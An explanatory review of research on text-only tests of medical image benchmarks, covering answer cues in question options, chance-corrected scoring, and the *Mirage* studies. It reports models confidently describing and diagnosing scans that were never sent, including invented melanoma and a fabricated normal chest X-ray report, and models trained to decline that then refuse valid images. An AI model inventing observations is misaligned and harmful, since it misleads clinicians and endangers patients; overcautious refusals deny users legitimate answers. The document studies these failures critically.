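Researchers use text-only tests to see how much questions depend on their images. They give a model the stem and options of each question without the image, then compare its score with its score when the images are included. If the two scores are close, either the text is enough to answer the questions or the model cannot get much information from the images.

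The score depends partly on how researchers remove the image and how they grade the replies. They can leave the image out without telling the model, so that the prompt still refers to it. They can tell the model that the image is missing and ask for a guess, or they can send a blank picture, as Liu and colleagues did with their questions about cancer scans. Many researchers mark a reply wrong if it points out that the image is missing, although a doctor would want that reply.

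### Four models on six benchmarks

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, removed the images without telling the models. The Stanford team tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Three of the six benchmarks were medical: VQA-RAD, MedXpertQA-MM (the image part of MedXpertQA), and MicroVQA, which has multiple-choice questions about microscope images. The others were MMMU-Pro, which has college-level questions with pictures, and two sets of questions about videos. The team used the same prompts with and without the images. The prompts described the questions as being about an image, and the multiple-choice prompts required exactly one answer.

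On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across the benchmarks and tended to be highest on the medical ones.

MMMU-Pro's developers removed questions that text-only models could solve, but GPT-5.1 still answered 829 of the remaining 1,730 (48%) correctly without images, about twice the chance level.

Asadi and colleagues then told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks, MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. They suggest that the model uses hidden patterns in the benchmark when it answers as if an image were present, but not when it is told to guess. If so, developers who screen questions by asking a model to guess will miss many that it could answer without the image.

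The drop is good evidence that the wording of the prompt matters, but why it matters is less certain. The comparison covers one model and one wording. The added instruction also asked for reasons and described the task as guesswork, and either could have changed how the model reached its answers. *Mirage Probes* (2026) describes a related distinction in the internal activity of two open models. Sometimes they seemed to answer from the text alone, and sometimes they seemed to invent visual content and answer from that.

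### Describing scans that do not exist

Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 open-ended questions about images in 20 categories, including X-rays, birds and circuit diagrams, and gave them to models without any images. On average, the models answered as if they could see a picture, with no sign of doubt, more than 60% of the time, which the team calls a mirage. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) reports mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0% for 14 models across ten subject areas.

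The invented details vary by model. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide that did not exist, GPT-5 described a kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

To find out which diagnoses a model invents, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose medical images without attaching any, although the prompt said there was one attachment. They made the request 200 times for each of five kinds of image: a chest X-ray, a brain MRI, a pathology slide, an image of a mole and an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity). "Normal" and replies with no diagnosis were among the most common answers, but diseases were more common overall. They included melanoma, other cancers and a type of heart attack that needs emergency treatment. Asking for a "final diagnosis" may have encouraged this, because it suggests there is something to diagnose.

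The same thing could happen in a clinic. If a patient's photograph of a mole fails to upload but the clinic's software still marks a file as attached, the model may describe an irregular dark lesion and diagnose melanoma. The doctor could not tell from the reply that the photograph never arrived, and might refer the patient for urgent treatment. An invented normal result could be more dangerous. When Asadi and colleagues asked GPT-5 about a chest X-ray they had not sent, it wrote a standard report describing clear lungs and no visible pneumothorax. A doctor relying on such a report could send home a patient with a collapsed lung.

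The simplest safeguard is for the software to check that an image has arrived before it calls the model. Relying on the model to flag a missing image is risky. Asadi and colleagues found that the companies' own chat apps flagged missing images more often than the same models did through the interfaces developers use, but not when the prompt mentioned an attachment.

Models can also be trained to decline when the image is missing or wrong. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, argue that models fail to do this because ordinary training data contain no missing or mismatched images. They trained ten open models to answer questions paired with the right image and to decline when the image was blank or wrong. Before training, the models gave unsupported answers to between 45% and 88% of the questions with blank or wrong images. Afterwards, the range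 was 3% to 18%. However, the trained models sometimes declined when the image was valid. In four training runs of one model, this happened between 3.5% and 25% of the time.

### A text-only model that beat the radiologists

Asadi and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model with 3 billion parameters that cannot process images. They used 100,000 questions and answers from the public part of ReXVQA, the chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On the private test questions, the model outscored every frontier model in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. It also wrote explanations that referred to the X-rays, and some of these explanations were indistinguishable from the benchmark's own.

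Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is very unlikely to have memorized the test questions. It must have learned how the wording of ReXVQA's questions and options relates to the correct answers, which shows that a model can get a high score without reading X-rays.

The comparison with radiologists is less impressive than it sounds because the human scores appear to come from the three residents tested by Pal and colleagues, who had not first studied 100,000 worked examples as the model had. Some of what the model learned may also be patterns in how GPT-4o wrote the questions, rather than medicine. When a radiologist reviewed 220 questions during development, 10.8% had several valid answers. A resident can only guess which of these GPT-4o marked as correct, but a model trained on GPT-4o's answer keys can learn which kind of answer is usually marked correct. After revising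 their method, Pal and colleagues found only two errors in a later set of 300 questions, so the final dataset may have fewer questions with several valid answers.

The result also does not show that frontier models use the same patterns. They would need to have learned these patterns from ReXVQA or similar data, and they can also use general medical knowledge or the X-ray itself. Researchers could check whether frontier models without images tend to answer the same questions correctly as the small model, after controlling for question difficulty.

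### How much accuracy is left after guessing?

The 70–80% reported in *Mirage* is a ratio, the score without images divided by the score with them. On MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 answered 877 of 2,000 questions correctly without images, or 43.85%. With images it scored 65.5%. The ratio is

43.85 / 65.5 ≈ 0.67,

so it retained about 67% of its accuracy. But chance level on these five-option questions is 20%, with or without the images. Subtracting it from both scores gives

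(43.85 − 20) / (65.5 − 20) = 23.85 / 45.5 ≈ 0.52.

GPT-5.1 therefore kept about 52% of its above-chance accuracy without the images. That is still a lot for a test that is supposed to involve images, but well below 67%.

The same calculation for the two Gemini models gives very different results:

| Model | Without images | With images | Retained | Retained after subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
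| GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |

All three models answered the same questions, so the ratio depends on the model as well as the benchmark. It falls if a model gets better at reading images, even if its score without them stays the same.

The figures for Gemini 3 Pro also conflict with one of the paper's main claims. Asadi and colleagues report that, for every model and benchmark, the score without images was larger than the gain from adding them. But Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM without images, and adding them raised its score by 39.9 points. The claim and these figures appear in different parts of the paper and may come from different runs. The claim is also weak, because it is true whenever a model keeps more than half of its accuracy without images, and that accuracy includes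 correct guesses.

#### Yes/no questions

Yes/no questions inflate the ratio even more, because random guessing scores 50%. Suppose a model scores 80% with images and can learn nothing from the text. Without images it will score about 50%, which is about 62.5% of its original accuracy, even though it has lost all of its accuracy above chance. The VQA-RAD questions in *Mirage* were all yes/no, which raises each model's average.

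The problem gets worse if one answer is much more common than the other. In *ModaLens* (2026), a model answered 3,199 yes/no questions about medical findings. It was right 93.1% of the time with both the image and the written report, and 84.6% of the time with only the question. It therefore kept 91% of its accuracy, but always answering "yes" would also have scored 84.6%, because "yes" was the correct answer to that share of the questions. Balanced accuracy, which averages the scores on the "yes" questions and the "no" questions, was 50% with only the question, the same as for always answering "yes".

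A score slightly above 50% can be equally uninformative. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a text-only model scored 55.3% on questions where always answering "no" scored 52.0%.

### When the total hides changed answers

Two scores can be almost identical even if the model got different questions right each time. Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JMed48k*, therefore compared models' answers question by question. They used 2,579 questions with images from Japan's licensing examinations for 11 health professions, and gave each question to 20 models with and without its images. Every question then has one of four outcomes for each model:

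| | Right without the image | Wrong without the image |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with the image** | *p*₁₁ | *p*₁₀ |
| **Wrong with the image** | *p*₀₁ | *p*₀₀ |

Each *p* is the share of questions with that outcome. The score with images is *p*₁₁ + *p*₁₀, and the score without them is *p*₁₁ + *p*₀₁. The net effect of the images is the difference, *p*₁₀ − *p*₀₁.

These are the results for four of the models, in percent, with the net effect in percentage points:

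| Model | *p*₁₁ | *p*₁₀ | *p*₀₁ | *p*₀₀ | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 53.2 | 26.6 | 3.7 | 16.6 | +22.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47.2 | 12.2 | 7.5 | 33.1 | +4.7 |
| Hulu-Med 4B | 14.8 | 8.3 | 8.0 | 68.9 | +0.3 |
| Hulu-Med 14B | 24.7 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 56.8 | −1.0 |

Hulu-Med 4B, a small medical model, scored 99% as high without images as with them, but only 64% of the questions it got right with images were still right without them. The total barely changed because it got about 214 questions right only with the image and about 206 right only without it.

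An image can also lead a model to the wrong answer. One question includes an X-ray of a 25-day-old girl's upper gut, taken after she swallowed a contrast liquid. She vomits after feeding but is gaining weight and has normal vital signs. Without the X-ray, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose to lay her on her right side. When given the X-ray, it diagnosed a twisted bowel and chose emergency surgery.

A model's answer can change even if it ignored the image, because models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Xun and colleagues tested models on 185 questions whose answer options were pictures. Commercial models averaged 58.6%, while the medical models, including Hulu-Med, averaged 19.8%, slightly below the chance level of 20.4%. They conclude that the medical models' changed answers were random variation. That is plausible, but choosing among several pictures may be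 harder than reading one, and some of these models also had trouble giving their answers in the required format. Running each question twice with the same image would show how many answers change by chance.

#### Which images matter most

The effect of removing images depends heavily on the examination. On the physicians' questions, the commercial models scored 87.5% with images and 81.8% without, a drop of 5.7 percentage points. On the public health nurses' questions, their score dropped by 39.8 percentage points, though there were only 36 of these questions.

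Nearly all the nurses' images were charts or tables. A question about a number in a chart rarely gives that number, while a question with a radiograph often includes the patient's symptoms and test results. Without the image, the commercial models' average score fell from 77.3% to 68.1% on questions with radiology images and from 75.1% to 37.0% on questions with chemical structures. In these examinations, the questions with radiology images were therefore a much weaker test of whether models use the image.

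#### Refusals

Xun and colleagues counted a refusal as a wrong answer. GPT-5 declined to answer 11.2% of the questions without images, and the smaller GPT-5 mini declined 20.3%, usually because the figure was missing. Leaving those questions out reduces the net effect from 22.9 to 17.0 points for GPT-5 and from 23.1 to 12.2 for GPT-5 mini. When asked to guess on the questions they had refused, the models got about 25% right, not much better than chance. They had evidently refused questions they could not answer from the text. That is the right response, but scoring it as wrong makes the images look more important.

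### Results for newer models

Researchers have since run text-only tests on several models released after those in *Mirage*. In *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering*, Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues (2026) used 286 five-option questions with images from the examinations that Polish doctors and dentists take to qualify as specialists. Like Asadi and colleagues, they removed the images without telling the models.

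The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, answered 226 questions correctly with the images (79.0%) and 194 without them (67.8%). It retained 86% of its accuracy, or 81% after subtracting chance from both scores. The pass mark for doctors is 60%, so GPT-5.6 would have passed on these questions without the images.

Pokrywka and colleagues also rated how much each question depends on its image. They judged that 140 of the 286 depend mainly on the image, with little useful clinical information in the text. GPT-5.6 still answered 76 of these correctly without the image (54%) and 103 with it (74%). Turning on the model's reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem before answering, raised its score on these questions from 60 to 76 without images, but only from 101 to 103 with them. Reasoning therefore mainly helped the model work out answers from the text.

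The paper's sample question shows how a model can answer correctly without the image. It comes with a CT scan of a patient's head after an injury and asks which statement about the condition shown is false. Four of the options describe an epidural hematoma, a collection of blood between the skull and the outer lining of the brain. The fifth describes bleeding from torn bridging veins, which causes a different condition, so a doctor could identify the false statement without looking at the scan.

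Ahmed and colleagues ran a broader but rougher test on five models. Three were commercial (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) and two were open (Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Llama 4 Scout). These are the average scores on the medical and biological questions, and how often the models declined to answer because there was no image:

| Questions | Without images | With images | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
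| MedXpertQA-MM | 41% | 43% | 3% |
| MicroVQA | 57% | 60% | 0% |
| ReXVQA | 61% | 74% | 13% |
| PathVQA | 28% | 46% | 37% |
| Chest radiographs | 31% | 67% | 36% |

The first three sets are multiple-choice, and the last two mix yes/no and open-ended questions. The models declined to answer much less often when they had options to choose from. The problem also occurs outside medicine. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) found that when 28 models answered science questions without their images, only 9.2% of replies mentioned that necessary visual evidence was missing.

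Images added only about one point on MedXpertQA-MM in this test, compared with almost 40 for Gemini 3 Pro in *Mirage*. The images clearly contain useful information, so a small drop without them can mean that a model reads them poorly. The test conditions may also have contributed to the small drop. Most of the models could write only 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words, which left little room for reasoning. GPT-5.5 returned empty responses to 79% of the questions without images. Even with images, the five models averaged 10% on MMMU-Pro, well below random guessing, so the setup must have prevented many correct answers.

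In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that open models averaged 62.63% across six medical datasets with the full input and 53.96% with text only, a gap of about nine points.

Another way to report the results is to count the questions that at least one model can answer without the image, as Asadi and colleagues did to filter benchmarks. But the more models are tested, the more likely it is that at least one guesses correctly. For 61% of the multiple-choice questions, at least one of Ahmed and colleagues' five models answered correctly without the image. With five random guessers, that figure would have been about 70%.

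### Where the correct answers come from

A model can answer without the image for several reasons, and they have different implications for the benchmark.

One way a model can answer correctly without the image is by using medical knowledge. A question in the Japanese physicians' examination shows a chart of the stages of chronic kidney disease and asks what the horizontal axis measures. The answer is protein in the urine, and anyone who has learned the classification can give it without interpreting the chart. Researchers could measure the effect of medical knowledge by asking doctors to answer the questions without the images. If the doctors did as well as the model, there would be no need to look for hidden patterns to explain the model's score.

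Base rates, or how common each answer is, can also raise a model's score without the image. Balanced accuracy reveals this effect on yes/no questions, as it did in *ModaLens*. For other questions, researchers can compare the model with a program that always gives the most common answer to each type of question.

A model may also have memorized test questions from its training data. Asadi and colleagues found that naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's scores without images on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. Memorized answers could explain this, but so could familiarity with the benchmark's style. Pokrywka and colleagues checked for memorization by asking models to pick out a question's original wording from several paraphrases. They concluded that memorization was negligible, but they tested the small GPT-5.4-nano and not GPT-5.6, which had the highest scores. New or private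 questions are a better check, and some models still scored well without images on Liu and colleagues' private oncology questions.

The remaining possibility is that a model has learned patterns specific to a dataset, as the small model trained on ReXVQA did. Such patterns can be hard to separate from medical knowledge. *PathoJev* (2026) describes two pathology models, the smaller of which scored 94.6% on PathVQA and the larger 95.1%. Without images, the smaller model scored 62.1% and the larger 86.2%. PathVQA's software made false statements by swapping in phrases, and some of the statements may be implausible to anyone who knows pathology. The larger model may have recognized them as medically unlikely, or it may have learned how the software builds them. Testing both models without images on new true and false statements written by pathologists would help show which.

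## How do the wording of the question and its options give the answer away?

Students who don't know the answer to an exam question can sometimes work it out from how the question is written. Billings and colleagues call these students "testwise" and list the cues they use. Many of these cues arise because the question writer starts with the correct answer, words it carefully, and then has to invent several wrong ones. A model that isn't given the image can use the same cues.

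These invented examples show five of the main ones, with the correct option in italics:

| Cue | Question and options | What gives the answer away |
|---|---|---|
| The correct option is longer or more specific | "What does this chest X-ray show?" Pneumonia; rib fracture; *fluid around the left lung with partial collapse of the lower lobe*; lung tumor | Only one option is as detailed as a real report |
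| Distractors contain absolute words | "What does this MRI scan suggest about the knee injury?" It always needs surgery; it never heals fully; *it often heals with physiotherapy*; it occurs only in athletes | Few medical statements are true without exception |
| The options are of mixed types | "What is the diagnosis?" (photograph of a rash) Skin biopsy; steroid cream; *psoriasis*; forearm | Only one option is a diagnosis |
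| The stem and the correct option share a word | "This patient has enlarged kidneys. What does the ultrasound scan show?" Gallstones; liver abscess; *polycystic kidney disease*; ovarian cyst | "Kidney" appears in both |
| The history names the disease in all but name | "A man becomes breathless minutes after a needle biopsy of his right lung, and has no breath sounds on that side. What does the X-ray show?" Pneumonia; *pneumothorax*; lung tumor; rib fracture | A doctor would suspect a pneumothorax before seeing the X-ray |

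Many other cues in the wording can give the answer away. If three of five options are "larger", "smaller" and "unchanged", the answer is almost certainly one of those three. Sometimes only one option fits the grammar of the question.

A question can contain a cue like this and still meet the covered-options criterion. The *BenchMarker* toolkit (2026) uses language models to look for flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks. It similarly has one rule that a question must have a single best answer and separate rules for cues such as option length and repeated words.

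Researchers who find a cue in a question still have to test whether models use it, by removing the cue and seeing whether the models' answers change.

### An audit of six datasets

Wang and colleagues audited 7,706 multiple-choice questions from six medical datasets. These were MedXpertQA-MM, the medical part of MMMU (a set of college-level questions with pictures), MedThinkVQA, the AMBOSS question bank, and quizzes from two medical journals, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). They gave the questions to open models in four forms and averaged the results over 13 model configurations:

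| What the models received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image, stem and options | 62.63% |
| Stem and options | 53.96% |
| Image and options | 43.84% |
| Options only | 29.71% |
| Nothing (random guessing) | 22.13% |

Removing the stem lowered the models' accuracy by about 19 percentage points, roughly twice as much as removing the image did. Some of that drop is unavoidable because the stem contains the question. But without the image, the models kept about 79% of their above-chance accuracy.

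With only the options, the models scored a modest 7.6 points above chance, but they had no special training in guessing. Wang and colleagues also trained a small model to answer from the options alone, using other questions from the same datasets and many from elsewhere. On unseen questions, it scored 57.8% on MedThinkVQA, where chance is 20%, but only 26.5% on MedXpertQA-MM. Its input included the dataset's name and measurements such as the length of each option, so these scores show how much information the options contain. An ordinary model may use much less of that information.

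Option length probably accounts for part of the difference between the datasets. The correct option was the single longest one in 38.5% of MedThinkVQA questions, about twice the rate expected by chance, but in only 14.8% of MedXpertQA-MM questions.

A model can also infer the question from the options. A list containing Guillain-Barré syndrome, myasthenia gravis, polio and polymyositis suggests a question about muscle weakness. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of twelve language models on written medical questions, reports that the strongest could reconstruct about 25% of hidden questions from their four options. Some of the models may have memorized the questions. *BenchMarker* counts a correct answer from the options alone as a shortcut only if the question the model reconstructs does not match the real one. Whether the model memorized the question or inferred it matters less for a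 test of image reading, because it isn't given the image either way.

#### Text and arrows in the image

Text in the image can also give the answer away. Wang and colleagues found 65 questions in which such text revealed the answer or strongly hinted at it. One is about a foreign body on an abdominal X-ray. The answer is a filter that traps blood clots, and its brand name is legible on the image. A text-only test can't detect this because it removes the clue along with the image.

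Arrows and circles that mark the abnormality are more common but seem to help less. Removing them from 200 questions lowered the accuracy of one Qwen model by 3.75 points and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 by 0.05.

### Removing one cue at a time

To find out which cues in the options affect the score, Wang and colleagues paired original questions with edited versions that removed one cue and left the medical content unchanged. They had GPT-5.4 propose the edits and told it to preserve the image, the stem, the answer key and the order of the options, and to leave a question alone if no safe edit was possible.

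For the length cue, the team took questions whose correct option was the longest and had GPT-5.4 lengthen one or two distractors until at least one was clearly longer than the correct option. GPT-5.4 was allowed to spell out abbreviations, such as "chronic obstructive pulmonary disease" for "COPD", but not to add a new diagnosis, number or body part.

Absolute words are harder to remove safely. Changing "never" to "rarely" in the distractor "This tumor never spreads" might make it true and give the question two correct answers. GPT-5.4 therefore had to replace such claims with less absolute ones that were still wrong.

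The third set dealt with cues of location and phrasing, where only the correct option mentions a place, direction, source or similar detail. The usual fix was to reword a distractor to match the correct option's form, for example by changing "chest radiograph" to "radiograph of the chest".

Wang and colleagues tested 17 model configurations on both versions of every question, 20 times each. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, after removing the cue:

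| Cue removed | Pairs | Accuracy | Choice of edited distractors | Choice of other distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 306 | −6.58 | +9.47 | −2.87 |
| Absolute words | 101 | −3.50 | +4.07 | −1.46 |
| Location and phrasing | 101 | −4.77 | +2.63 (46 pairs) | −0.69 (46 pairs) |

The drops varied widely between models, but not consistently with their size. Removing the length cue lowered a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy by 10.7 points, but the largest MedGemma model lost more (9.3 points) than the two smaller ones (8.0 each). GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the study, lost 1.8 points for length, 1.4 for absolute words and 0.5 for location and phrasing, and all three drops could be due to chance. These cues may therefore distort comparisons between models more than they inflate the best scores.

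#### How reviewers checked the edits

A careless edit could lower accuracy by making a question unclear or giving it a second correct answer. Five reviewers (two senior clinicians and three medically trained annotators) therefore checked a sample of 150 edits, 50 for each cue. They judged whether the original cue could have helped someone guess, whether the edited question was still medically valid with one best answer, and whether the edit had reduced the cue.

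The reviewers rated 142 of the edited questions as valid and had minor concerns about the other eight. They judged that the edit fully reduced the cue in 91 questions, partly reduced it in 57 and did not reduce it in two. Because many edits left some of the cue in place, the models may depend on these cues more than the drops in accuracy suggest.

But the reviewers approved edits rather than answering the questions blind, so they could have missed a distractor that had become a second defensible answer. About 70% of the edits had no human review.

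#### Where the answers went

Even if every edited question is valid, a drop in accuracy doesn't show that the cue was responsible, because the new wording might be harder to follow. In that case, the extra wrong answers should be spread over all the distractors.

The models' answers shifted to the distractors that GPT-5.4 had edited. Out of every 1,000 answers to the length questions, the models chose the edited distractors about 95 more times, the correct answer about 66 fewer times, and the untouched distractors about 29 fewer times. This shift is much stronger evidence that the models were responding to the edited options than the drop in accuracy is, because general confusion would not produce this pattern.

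That still doesn't prove that length was the reason, because extra words can make a distractor more plausible as well as longer. To test this, Wang and colleagues had another model shorten the correct option and leave everything else unchanged, then showed the models only the options. The models chose the correct option 6.79 points less often. In 71 of these questions, the correct option stopped being the longest, and the models chose the longest distractor 4.82 points more often.

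That distractor's wording was the same in both versions, so it can't have been chosen more often because it became more plausible. Some of the increase would have happened anyway, because when the correct option is chosen less often, the other options must be chosen more often, and shortening an option may remove useful detail. Still, the two experiments changed different options and both shifted answers towards a longer one, which is good evidence that length matters.

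The evidence for location and phrasing is weaker. In 46 of the 101 pairs, only the distractors changed, and the shift towards the edited distractors was smaller. In seven of these pairs, the edit also made a distractor the longest option, but the shift was about the same size without them, so length does not explain it.

### The Illusion of Readiness

In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research removed the images from questions that doctors had judged impossible to answer without them. They started with the JAMA and NEJM quizzes, then chose a smaller set of NEJM questions and changed the options in several ways. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, but the sequence of tests shows how a model can answer when the stem contains almost no information.

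These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-5:

| Questions | With images | Without images |
|---|---|---|
| JAMA (1,141 questions) | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| NEJM (743 questions) | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| NEJM questions that need the image (175) | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| The same 175, options in a new order | 70.9% | 32.0% |
| The same 175, one distractor replaced by "Unknown" | 71.7% | 42.9% |
| The same 175, all distractors replaced by irrelevant ones | 90.9% | 20.0% |

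Removing the images hardly affected GPT-5's score on JAMA but lowered its NEJM score by 13 points. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 10 points on JAMA and 15 on NEJM. The older GPT-4o lost only 1 point on JAMA but almost 30 on NEJM. These results fit the ratings of three board-certified clinicians, who had separately judged that most JAMA questions could be answered from the text, while NEJM questions depended heavily on the image.

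#### Questions that need the image

Gu and colleagues next tested models on 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed required the image. The text contained no helpful clues, and the stem was often just "What is the diagnosis?" Without the image, a model should have scored about 20%, the chance level.

Without the images, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 each scored 37.7%, the score expected from answering about 22% of the questions correctly and guessing on the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.1%. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% because it usually declined to answer.

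One of the questions asks for a diagnosis and offers carcinoid syndrome, dermatomyositis, endocarditis, lichen planus and porphyria. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini all chose dermatomyositis, the correct answer, without the image. They chose it again when the options were in a different order.

#### Changing the options

Without images, reordering the options lowered GPT-5's score from 37.7% to 32.0%. Gu and colleagues suggest that models had learned patterns in the order of the options. They may be right, but the difference is only ten questions, and o4-mini's score did not change. With images, GPT-5's score rose by nearly 5 points after the same reordering, which suggests how much these scores can vary for no obvious reason.

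Replacing one distractor with "Unknown" raised GPT-5's score without images to 42.9%. "Unknown" was arguably the right choice without an image, but GPT-5 evidently rarely selected it. Ruling out one of five options raises the chance of a correct guess from 20% to 25%, which is enough to explain most of the increase.

The most informative test replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. As the number replaced rose from one to four, GPT-5's score without images fell steadily from 33.1% to 20.0%, which is chance level. The correct option was still on the list, so GPT-5 must have been using something about the original wrong options.

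This could be because the distractors contained a cue, such as several of them being variations on the correct answer, or because the models had memorized the questions. Gu and colleagues point out that many of the questions are publicly available and may have been in the models' training data. If the stem is only "What is the diagnosis?", only the five options together identify the question, so replacing the distractors makes a memorized question unrecognizable. It also removes any cues, so this test can't separate the two explanations. Unpublished questions in the same style could, because a model would still beat chance on them if it relied on cues but not if it relied on memory.

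With images, the same replacements raised GPT-5's score from 66.3% to 90.9%. The pictures and stems did not change, so the improvement came entirely from distractors that were easier to rule out. A benchmark developer could raise scores by almost 25 points this way without any model getting better at reading images.

#### Substituting the image

Gu and colleagues also tested whether a new image would change the models' answers. They chose 40 NEJM questions whose answers were closely tied to visible features, then replaced each image with one showing a disease that was among the distractors. The question and options stayed the same, but a different option was now correct.

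GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. Gu and colleagues take the drop as evidence that models rely on learned associations between images and answers instead of interpreting the images. They acknowledge that the questions may also have become harder because the new images were more ambiguous or showed the disease less clearly.

NEJM presumably picked the original images as striking examples, while the replacements came from a Google image search. Gu and colleagues checked by hand that each replacement matched its disease label, but a doctor still might not be able to choose the right diagnosis from it. If doctors' scores also fell by 30 points, we could learn little about the models from their drop.

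The scores after the substitution also show that the models used the images to some extent. A model that ignored the image and repeated its old answer would get almost every altered question wrong, but GPT-5 got more than half right. When Gu and colleagues replaced the dermatomyositis picture with one of endocarditis or lichen planus, GPT-5 changed its answer to match, but when shown porphyria it still answered dermatomyositis.

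### Why a clinician can need an image that a model does not

When clinicians agree that a question needs its image, they are judging that the text gives no medical reason to prefer one option. They may have been right about all 175 NEJM questions. GPT-5 still beat chance because it had learned other ways to choose during training, such as using patterns in the options or recalling the quiz.

So a clinician's judgment that an image is necessary does not show that a model needs it. Adding more clinicians doesn't solve this. The three who rated the benchmarks agreed closely on which ones people could answer from text alone (kappa = 0.90), but they could all have missed a cue that a model uses. GPT-5.6's results on the Polish specialist examinations also suggest that a model may not need an image that clinicians consider necessary.

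A developer who wants to know whether models need the image has to test them without it. A question that current models cannot answer from the text alone may be answerable by a better model. The test also does not assess the image itself. If a model picks "dermatomyositis" without the image, the test does not show whether a doctor would find that diagnosis in the image, or whether the image supports a second diagnosis equally well.

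### When is patient history a legitimate clue?

Deleting every helpful detail from the stem would remove many cues, but it would also remove information doctors need. Wang and colleagues argue that no type of detail is always legitimate or always a shortcut. A chest tube may be the finding a question asks about, or it may give away a diagnosis the model was supposed to find elsewhere in the image. The patient's age, sex and symptoms can also be either legitimate information or a shortcut.

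One way to tell whether the history gives the answer away is to keep it the same, change the image, and see whether the answer changes. Suppose the stem describes four days of fever and cough, and the options are pneumonia, pneumothorax, a rib fracture and a normal chest X-ray. If the X-ray shows a white patch, the answer is pneumonia. But some patients with a fever and a cough have a clear X-ray, and then the answer is "normal". The history helps the reader interpret a patch, but the answer still depends on the image.

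Now suppose the options are pneumonia, bleeding in the lung, fluid from heart failure and a tumor. All four can cause a white patch, but the fever and cough favor pneumonia, so a model can choose it without looking at the X-ray.

The same sentence about fever and cough is therefore a fair clue in the first question and a shortcut in the second, because the options differ. Whether it counts as a shortcut also depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. The second question could be reasonable in a test of clinical diagnosis, where doctors are expected to use the history, but it would be a bad question in a test of image interpretation.

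#### Background details

Details such as a patient's ethnicity, occupation or housing are often unnecessary. Wang and colleagues deleted or neutralized them in 302 questions, and reviewers confirmed that all 50 edits they sampled were medically valid. Accuracy changed little on average, from a drop of 1.29 points for the Qwen3.5 models to a slight rise for MedGemma.

Adding such a detail can still change an individual answer. In a case that Wang and colleagues chose as an illustration, GPT-5.4-mini correctly identified a rare lung tumor from the images and history. When the researchers added that the patient identified as Black, the model changed its answer to sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, and cited the patient's race as a reason. Race can be relevant to how likely sarcoidosis is, but it should not have outweighed the findings that pointed to the tumor.

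In another case, the added sentence was that the patient needed a Spanish interpreter. GPT-5.4-mini, working without the image, changed its diagnosis from one parasitic liver disease to another that it associated with Spanish-speaking patients. The stem did not mention where the patient had lived or traveled. Smaller models may react to even smaller cues. *Prompts Without Evidence* (2026) found that mentioning MRI changed their predictions before they received any scan.

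#### Text that already contains the answer

Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, tested what happens when the text and the image disagree. They asked models whether each of 1,000 chest X-rays was normal or abnormal, and supplied text from the patient's record. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time with the text, whether or not it also had the image, and 67% of the time with only the image. When the text came from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, its accuracy fell to 18%. When the X-ray was swapped instead, GPT-5 still gave the original patient's diagnosis 82% of the time. Telling the models to prioritize the image made no meaningful difference.

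The text clearly influenced GPT-5's answers more than the image did, but this could be reasonable. If GPT-5 is right 83% of the time from the text and 67% from the image, it should usually follow the text when they conflict. Restrepo and colleagues describe the text in some places as the patient's history and in others as the radiologist's report. A report that describes fluid around the lung already contains the answer, and this dataset's answer key also comes from the reports.

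They tested distraction more fairly by adding up to five invented earlier reports, mostly about other parts of the body, such as the knee or wrist. If the X-ray was abnormal, the added reports were normal, and vice versa. A normal knee is no reason to change the reading of a chest X-ray. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 86% to 84%, while the accuracy of LLaVA 1.5, an older open model, fell from 79% to 66%.

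## When the image is supplied, do models use it?

A model that scores well without an image may still use the image when it has one, just as a medical student who can guess many diagnoses from the patient's history will still look at the X-ray. Text-only tests measure how well a model can answer from the text alone, so they can't show whether its answers came from the text or the image when it had both.

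A model's score without the image also depends on how it responds when it has no X-ray to read. In a 2026 audit of eight AI systems, *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, a German team replaced every chest X-ray with the same picture of random noise, and then with the same photograph of a cat. Three of the vision-language models answered only "no" to questions about findings, though one of them usually refused to answer about the cat because there was no chest. They kept their correct "no" answers and lost all their correct "yes" answers, so their scores depended on how many questions had "no" as the correct answer, not on how well they read X-rays.

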